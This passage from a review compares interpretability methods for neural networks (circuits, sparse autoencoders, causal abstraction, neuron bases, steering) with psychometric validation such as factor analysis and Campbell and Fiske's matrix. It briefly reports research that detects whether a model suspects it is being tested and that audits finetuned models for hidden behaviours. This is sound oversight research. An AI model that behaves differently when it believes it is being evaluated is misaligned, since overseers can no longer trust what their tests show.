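They also ran easier tests that compared each circuit with 100 random ones. To pass, a circuit's probability of beating a random one had to be significantly above 90 per cent, which in practice meant beating at least 96 of the 100. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits approximated the model even better than random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary, though they fall short of the ideal.

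For the same two circuits, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit alone when the replacement activations came from prompts with changed key words, but not when they were set to zero. This result casts doubt on removal as a measure. Whether a circuit looks necessary can depend on the form of ablation, so a confirmatory test has to fix that form in advance too.

### Thresholds that a claim cannot fail

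McCann did set thresholds in advance. Besides rotating separately trained networks onto one another, McCann tried to explain the two-layer bracket network completely, and specified four measures on which the explanation had to meet a threshold.

| Measure | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in output probabilities (KL divergence) | Below 0.0001 | Missed, at 1.74 times the threshold |
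| Largest mean squared difference in weights | Below 0.001 | 0 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured effects of patching one component | Above 0.99 | Passed |
| Correlation of predicted and measured losses after ablating one component | Above 0.99 | Passed |

The three passes are empty, as McCann says openly. The explanation was the trained network itself, slightly rewritten and annotated with the role of each part, so its weights could not differ from the network's. The predicted effects came from integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slope of the output along a straight line from the component's average activation to its actual one. But adding up a function's slope between two points gives the difference between its values there:

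∫ f′(t) dt = f(b) − f(a)

That difference is the effect that the method was supposed to predict. A correlation near one shows only that the computer added accurately.

McCann's original plan called for a specification independent of the trained weights and a predictor that uses the slope at a single point. This predictor's correlations with the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks, so it would have failed in all five. McCann replaced both the specification and the predictor, for stated technical reasons, but kept the thresholds. Fixing a threshold in advance prevents a researcher from lowering it later, but not from changing what it applies to. When McCann used one network to predict effects in others trained from different seeds, the test could fail, and did, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69.

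### Dictionaries with the attributes fixed

A supervised dictionary is the closest analogue of a factor model with fixed loadings. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built one for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They labeled each prompt with three attributes. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", these are the name to predict (Mary), the repeated name (John) and the order in which the two names first appear. They then used the labels to estimate a direction for each attribute value from the model's activations.

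In a supervised dictionary, the researcher specifies which features are present in each prompt, and the data determine only their directions. Earlier, transposing the data table put an SAE's codes in the position of loadings. In that table, the researcher has fixed the zeros, as in Jöreskog's method. (Makelov and colleagues do not make this comparison.)

The supervised dictionary passed the tests, so it provided a standard for judging SAEs. One test replaces each activation a with its reconstruction â and checks whether the model can still do the task. The reverse test keeps only what the reconstruction misses, by replacing a with the average reconstruction plus (a − â), and checks whether the model now fails. Another measures how few latents must change to make the model treat one name as another. This test ignores the latents' labels, because an SAE might allow precise control through features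 that nobody thought to name. The last test checks whether latents match the attributes, or combinations of them, and affect the output accordingly.

SAEs found interpretable latents for the task but gave less control than the supervised dictionary. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts needed fewer changes per edit than those trained on general text. When two attributes occurred in the same place, the task-trained SAEs tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight. They also split binary attributes into many latents without a clear interpretation.

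The quality of the standard depends on which attributes researchers choose. Makelov and colleagues note that not every choice gives a good dictionary, and that researchers must check their dictionary before using it to judge an SAE. If they try several choices and keep the best, that step is exploratory. The approach also needs a task whose relevant attributes people can list, which is easier for a template sentence with two names than for most of what a language model does.

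### Dormant pathways and unnaturally large changes

An intervention can change the output in the expected way and still misrepresent how the network works. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the text contains a legal citation and −1 if it does not. The second is 0 for every real text. The next layer outputs only the second number, so citations have no effect on the output.

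A researcher now patches the direction (0.707, 0.707) from a text with a citation, (1, 0), into a text without one, (−1, 0). The activation's component along this direction rises from −0.707 to 0.707, which adds 1.414 × (0.707, 0.707) = (1, 1). The new activation is (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1. The patch has used information about citations to activate a pathway that is dormant on all real texts, but the result looks as if the network transmits that information along this direction. Patching either number separately would not have changed the output.

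Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that methods that search for a direction to patch can produce illusions of this kind. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad because it can include even intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how the earlier study trained and evaluated its methods.

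Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. In the two-number example, the direction does let the researcher control the output. That is enough if control is the only goal, but a researcher who wants to know what the network does with citations in ordinary text has the wrong answer.

Very large changes cause a similar problem. Suppose a latent's activation never exceeds 5 on real text, and a neuron in the next layer outputs max(0, s − 20) when the latent's activation is s. The neuron outputs 0 on all real text. If a researcher steers with a strength of 50, the neuron outputs 30, and the model may do something that the latent never causes in normal use. Makelov and colleagues add that editing becomes trivial if the researcher replaces the entire activation with the target. A test of steering should therefore use only strengths that occur naturally, and compare the result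 with the effect of an equally large push in a random direction.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Many of these methods fit within causal abstraction, a framework that Geiger (2025) extends to cover patching, causal scrubbing, SAEs and steering. In this framework, an algorithm explains a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. To find that part, researchers train an alignment map, which converts the network's activations into new coordinates and assigns some of them to the algorithm's variables.

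In a simple algorithm for completing the prompt "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", one variable records whether the giver was named first or second. Here its value is "second", so the algorithm answers Juana. If the researcher copies in the value "first" from another prompt, the algorithm's answer changes to Kristi. The researcher then copies the corresponding coordinates in the network from that prompt, converts the result back into an activation and checks whether the network also answers Kristi. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the algorithm and network agree.

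*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations, so a sufficiently flexible map can identify each input, compute the algorithm's variables itself and store them in the new coordinates. Another is that every possible output has some activation that produces it, so the map can convert the altered coordinates into an activation that gives the required answer. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network contributes little more than a unique label for each input.

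Experiments showed that such maps can be learned. With a flexible nonlinear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised Pythia models on 100 per cent of swaps, although these models could not do the task at all. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the most flexible map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model began to master the task only at around step 3,000. A linear map was almost perfect only in the fully trained model.

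This resembles Horn and Knapp's result for Guilford's theory, where Procrustes rotation produced support even for random hypotheses. Sutter and colleagues do not mention factor analysis. Their linear maps are also essentially rotations, but rotating a whole layer to fit one or two variables allows much less freedom than a nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear results but say they cannot formally justify this. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had partly learned the task themselves.

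Two of the six steps, comparing against a baseline and testing on fresh data, would have exposed the problem. An untrained network is a suitable baseline, and the nonlinear map matched the algorithm to it just as well. Fresh data helped only when they differed enough from the training data. Holding out prompts with familiar names was not enough, but in an additional experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested the map on names absent from its training data and found that its accuracy was low.

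### Several circuits for one behaviour

Many explanations may pass a test even when it has strict rules about what counts as a match. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

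Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

Several interpretations can fit a single neuron. Suppose its activation is the sum of the two inputs, A and B, so it is 0 if neither is true, 1 if one is and 2 if both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and "A and B" if it is between 1 and 2. Both descriptions are accurate, and each can be part of a different account of the whole network. XOR can also be described as either "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

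Larger networks had more explanations. In the search that began with circuits, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but did not make the explanation unique. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

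These are the counterparts of equivalent factor models, except that the perfectly aligned algorithms had also passed intervention tests. Choosing the smallest circuit does not show which explanation is right, since several can be equally small and an extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different account. It is unknown whether the problem is as severe in language models, because nobody can list all their circuits. Claudia Shi and colleagues showed that for realistic tasks even one circuit that meets every criterion is hard to find.

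### Wording the claim to fit the evidence

If many explanations can pass the same test, the conclusion has to be weaker than "this is how the network does it". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose to match claims to evidence with a ladder of three rungs due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, the next is the effect of interventions, and the highest is what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Applied to legal citations, the ladder gives something like this:

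| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The latent is active on legal citations | Activations on fresh texts, including near misses |
| Removing the latent makes the model worse at completing legal citations | Ablation on many texts, compared with removing random latents |
| Without the latent, the model would not have completed this citation | Ablation on this text, with a statement of what else stays fixed |
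| This is the mechanism for legal citations | Evidence that rules out other mechanisms as well |

Joshi and colleagues regard claims about particular cases as largely unverifiable without further assumptions. This seems too pessimistic for neural networks, because a researcher can rerun the network on the same text with one latent set to zero and observe the result. The rerun does not establish whether zero was the right replacement, or whether the network would ever be in that state without intervention.

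AI models classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers in a study of how well published claims match their evidence. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 99 (54 per cent) were worded more strongly than the method supported. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of such claims, 64 per cent, and applied papers the lowest, 35 per cent.

The overall figure is uncertain. When the same AI model repeated the classification through an automated procedure, the rate fell to 42 per cent. Joshi and colleagues had decided beforehand that agreement among seven AI models should exceed 0.6 on a standard scale, but agreement on the strength of the wording reached only 0.56. The rate also depends on their rule that verbs such as "encodes" and "represents" belong on the highest rung, though many researchers use them loosely. They stress that strong wording does not make a finding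 wrong, and mention a paper that claimed to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm. Several groups have since replicated its results. Under their rule about verbs, "this latent represents legal citations" is a claim on the highest rung, and a researcher who has only a list of activating texts should say "is active on" instead.

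## Agreement with other methods and prediction of outside outcomes

A latent can be something that only an SAE would find, even if its label still fits on new texts and ablating it changes the output. Psychologists have the same worry about a factor that appears only in questionnaires, so they check whether other ways of measuring the trait agree and whether the factor predicts anything outside the data it came from.

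### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described a design for the first check. The researcher measures several traits by several methods and correlates all the scores. For convergent validity, scores for the same trait should agree across methods. For discriminant validity, they should also agree more than scores for different traits do, even when those come from a single method.

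Suppose a questionnaire and friends' ratings both measure extraversion and conscientiousness, and the two traits correlate at 0.2. Each score is t times the trait, plus m times a method effect, plus noise. A method effect shifts all of a person's scores from one method, as when someone gives flattering answers throughout a questionnaire. If the two method effects are unrelated, the correlations are:

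| Pair of scores | Formula | Strong traits (t = 0.7, m = 0.5) | Strong methods (t = 0.5, m = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | t² | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.2t² + m² | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.2t² | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The scores meet both requirements when traits strongly influence them. When the measurement method strongly influences them instead, the questionnaire's extraversion scores correlate more with its conscientiousness scores than with friends' reports of extraversion.

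Two easier checks would miss this problem. The first is to give people the same measure twice. If only the noise changes, their scores correlate at t² + m² = 0.74 in both cases. The second is an exploratory analysis of the four scores, which gives two components with eigenvalues above one in both cases, and these would replicate in a new sample. After rotation, the components are extraversion and conscientiousness if the traits are strong, and "questionnaire" and "friends" if the methods are strong.

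### The matrix for SAE features

*Case Study*, a page on SAE features in the Mechanistic Validity guide, draws up such a matrix, in which the four methods are two SAE seeds, probing and weight analysis. It fills in only the comparison between the two seeds, where it reports low to moderate agreement, and leaves all the cells that bear on validity empty. By Campbell and Fiske's definitions, the agreement between seeds is a reliability, like the 0.74 above, because a second seed repeats the same method.

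A small version with SAE latents, probes and neurons as the methods could use two easily confused concepts, legal citations and academic references. (This layout is original to this report.) For each text, the researcher records how strongly each method detects each concept. That gives six scores and 15 correlations:

| Comparison | Correlations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept, different methods | 6 | Latent for legal citations with probe for legal citations |
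| Different concepts, same method | 3 | Latent for legal citations with latent for academic references |
| Different concepts, different methods | 6 | Latent for legal citations with probe for academic references |

The six correlations in the top row should be the highest. If the two latents correlate mainly with each other, both may track "numbered reference". As in any dictionary search, the researcher has to choose the latents and neurons using different texts from those used to compute the correlations.

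High agreement is also less informative when every method is accurate. Two detectors that each correlate at 0.9 with human labels will correlate at about 0.81 with each other even if their errors are unrelated, and they may rely on different parts of the activation. A correlation well above 0.81 would mean that they also make the same mistakes, which is better evidence that they detect the same thing in the network.

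Makelov and colleagues had already compared SAE latents with a supervised dictionary in 2024, so *Case Study* overstates the gap when it concludes that no cross-method comparisons exist. Klotz and colleagues' image pairs, which differ in one attribute, also provide a discriminant test. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg have since matched latents across two embedding models, a kind of comparison that *Case Study* describes as untested. These studies fill only scattered cells of the matrix, and none reports all of it for a set of related concepts. Supporting a label such as "deception" requires the full matrix, because sarcasm and fiction could activate the same latent.

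### Explanations in words, checked by other means

A newer method has undergone a wider range of checks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one language model to turn an activation into a written explanation and another to turn the explanation back into an activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, as in an SAE, but the encoding is a few paragraphs of English. The reconstructions explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance.

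One check compares the written explanations with an earlier finding about rhyme. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues used sparse dictionaries to show that Claude Haiku 3.5, after a line ending in "grab it", represents the rhyme "rabbit" before it starts the next line. The explanations for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, mention a rabbit at the same point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The rhyme changed in about half of the attempts.

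The researchers' best evidence for the explanations comes from outside the network, in the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They also report agreement with SAE features, but this is weaker support because both methods use the same model's activations.

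Individual statements in the explanations are often false. For example, an explanation for a text about Korean historical records may name a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme and claims that recur over neighbouring tokens are more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to detect whether Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested, and it wrongly flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which involved a user designing a test.

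### Neurons as axes

Neurons have an advantage over the other methods in the matrix because the architecture fixes their axes, so nobody has to choose them. In a transformer's feedforward blocks, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes first changes what the network computes. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, as in the four-test battery, the coordinates become 0 and −1.41. ReLU turns both into 0, and rotating back gives 0 and 0 instead of 1 and 0.

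This does not hold for the residual stream, the running vector from which every block reads and to which it adds its output. A block reads the vector h by multiplying it by a table of weights W. If we rotate h by R and adjust the weights to match, the block receives

(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

as before. Rotating the weights that write to the stream in the same way leaves the whole computation unchanged. This is rotational indeterminacy again, and it affects many SAEs, because researchers often train them on the residual stream. In practice the coordinates are not quite arbitrary. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, from 2023, provisionally blames Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the updates for each coordinate separately. That makes the alignment a by-product of training and gives no reason to expect a coordinate to mean anything.

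Researchers gave up on neurons because so many respond to unrelated inputs. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they gave up too soon. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer architectures, and explains many apparent mixtures as growth during training, as when a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend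 on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more exact measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feedforward blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. Strong activations simulated from the descriptions also undid 73 per cent of the restorable damage from ablating a neuron.

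The 95 per cent comes from a comparison with random text, which contains few near misses. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found random directions in BERT as meaningful as neurons, so good descriptions alone are not a reason to prefer the neuron axes to others.

A neuron's output may be easier to interpret than the inputs that activate it. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) read these directions with the J-lens, a technique for finding the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth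 Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the sampled cases, and their outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

This claim differs from Cammarata's. A neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts has one output, but an ordinary reading of its top texts would give it two meanings. The two results support each other only weakly. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, they are closer to measures of two different traits than to two measures of the same trait.

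### Objections to neurons

The axes that an architecture fixes may not match the features we want to name. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents two features along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways neurons can have mixed meanings without superposition. The tests in a psychologist's battery are also axes fixed in advance. Thurstone looked for factors because a single test, such as paper folding with written instructions, may draw on several abilities.

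Whether neurons line up with meaningful features therefore has to be measured, and the results vary. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that principal components described the image model AlexNet better than neurons did. Cammarata could attribute this to AlexNet's architecture, which dates from 2012. That explanation does not apply to *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026), which examined language models and found that even the neurons most relevant to a concept also respond to others. However, a neuron's activations for different concepts tended to fall in different ranges, which gives some support to Tigges and colleagues' focus on strong activations.

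*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the sparsity result more directly. It measures how many neurons 23 models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The largest model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer, while SAEs commonly use between 50 and a few hundred latents. (An SAE usually damages the model's predictions more, so the comparison favours the SAE.) Tigges and colleagues had also left out the shared expert, a block that processes every token. With the shared expert included, their model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons instead of 7.8.

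SAEs may nevertheless have no advantage over neurons for tracing circuits, where researchers expected one. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons are as sparse a basis for this as SAE latents. Neurons did worse in earlier comparisons, but those used the outputs of the feedforward blocks, which lie in the residual stream and so have no privileged basis.

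### Broad factors and single items

Agreement between methods does not show that a factor is useful. Personality factors do predict outcomes such as health and job performance. In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?* (2019), Christopher Soto tried to replicate 78 published associations between the Big Five and life outcomes. 87 per cent of the attempts gave a significant result in the expected direction, and the effects were typically 77 per cent as strong as the original ones.

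The factor may still predict outcomes less well than the questionnaire items behind it. Anne Seeboth and René Mõttus compared the two in *Successful Explanations Start with Accurate Descriptions* (2018), using 8,719 members of a British birth cohort and 40 outcomes. They fitted one set of models to the Big Five scores and another to the 50 individual items, then tested both on people left out of the fitting. The items explained almost twice as much variance on average, and they lost little of their predictive power when the researchers statistically removed the Big Five from them.

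Separate items can predict an outcome better than their total score even if a factor explains why the items correlate. Suppose ten items each load 0.6 on a factor. If an outcome correlates at 0.3 with the factor, the total score explains 7.6 per cent of the outcome's variance and a single item explains 3.2 per cent. If the outcome instead correlates at 0.3 with whatever is specific to one item, that item explains 5.8 per cent and the total score about 0.1 per cent. A model that weights every item separately can handle both cases if there are enough people to estimate the weights. The items' success therefore counts against the assumption that the factor links personality to the outcome, but it does not refute the factor as an account of why the items correlate.

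### SAE latents as detectors

An SAE computes its code from the activation, much as a psychologist computes factor scores from questionnaire items, so the code cannot contain any information that the activation lacks. The code might still help with prediction when examples are scarce, because if a latent already represents the concept, there is little left to learn.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or the names of basketball players. They trained probes on the 16 or 128 SAE latents that differed most between the two classes, and compared them with five standard methods applied directly to the activations of Gemma-2-9B. For each task they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on test data, once with SAE probes among the options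 and once without. Choosing on validation data avoids crediting SAEs with wins that appear only in the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. SAE probes also did not improve the average score when examples were few or classes were unequal, and they did worse than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong. On eight tasks with altered test prompts (in another language, for example, or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures), they often generalised worse than logistic regression. The failure with few examples is the most damaging result, because a ready-made set of concepts should have helped most there.

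Neurons give similar results when used as detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, even though the architecture fixes the neurons' axes.

### Steering

Researchers hope to use features to steer models as well as to make predictions from activations. AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept into its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Prompting and finetuning both scored higher than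 steering with SAE latents.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute much of this to the choice of latents. They matched latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and removed latents that had little effect on the output. They kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag and chose a steering strength for each. With these choices, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes little compute, but did worse than prompting. They tuned the procedure on one layer and seven forums, and held out a second layer and four other forums for testing.

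Their result shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE has a good latent for whatever concept a user wants, because the procedure keeps only the concepts for which it found a good latent. AxBench starts from a list of concepts, which is a harder task and, for many purposes, the relevant one.

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them by label accuracy and by steering score. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.30, which means that in about 65 per cent of pairs the SAE with the more accurate labels also steered better. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and absent for those with many active latents. Wang and colleagues then steered with the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by about half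 over the previous best selection method, but the correlation with label accuracy fell to about zero.

Both scores come from language-model judges, and a shared method would tend to raise the correlation, as in Campbell and Fiske's second row. The weak correlation is therefore hard to attribute to a difference in method. Label accuracy and steering seem to measure different properties of a latent, and a high score on one is poor evidence for a high score on the other.

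### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, think these tests evaluate SAEs on the wrong job. In probing and steering, the researcher names the concept beforehand, and labelled examples or a prompt usually work better than an SAE. SAEs are useful for finding concepts the researcher doesn't yet know. The full title of the 2025 version adds "Not to Act on Known Concepts". In the conference version, *Position* (2026), they drop those words and say only that SAEs "may be less effective" for known concepts.

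Their main example is Movva and colleagues' study of news headlines. An SAE trained on embeddings of the headlines supplies thousands of candidate concepts, the researcher selects latents that predict how many readers click, and a language model describes each one. These hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from topic models, word counts or direct prompting, and human raters found them more helpful. The other example is Lindsey and colleagues' discovery of the planned rhyme, which few people would have thought to train a probe for.

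The results on known concepts mostly fit this argument. Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks all start from a given concept, and so does AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen's reply is a partial exception because well-chosen latents nearly matched finetuning, but that result is consistent with the softer wording of 2026.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAEs on tasks that look like discovery, such as finding spurious correlations and faulty labels in datasets. The SAEs found some, but simple methods without an SAE then did about as well. This weakens the claim that the distinction cleanly separates successes from failures. The result is not decisive, because a baseline designed after an SAE has revealed a problem does not show that anyone would have looked for the problem without the SAE.

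SAEs also have newer competitors for this job, which now matter more as baselines than topic models and word counts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used written explanations to trace the Russian answers to faulty training data, and Shone and Dunlap found that neurons help an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in finetuned models.

Discovery tolerates missed examples, one weakness of SAEs, better than detection does. A latent for protests may miss many headlines about protests, which would make it a poor detector, but it can still suggest a hypothesis about them. The researcher can then test that hypothesis by counting clicks on new headlines about protests, without using the SAE. This is the confirmatory step that Jöreskog recommended. A concept missing from the dictionary is harder to catch, because it never becomes a hypothesis. Many latents do not recur when an SAE is retrained with a new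 seed, so a search through a single dictionary is likely to miss concepts that another run would have found.
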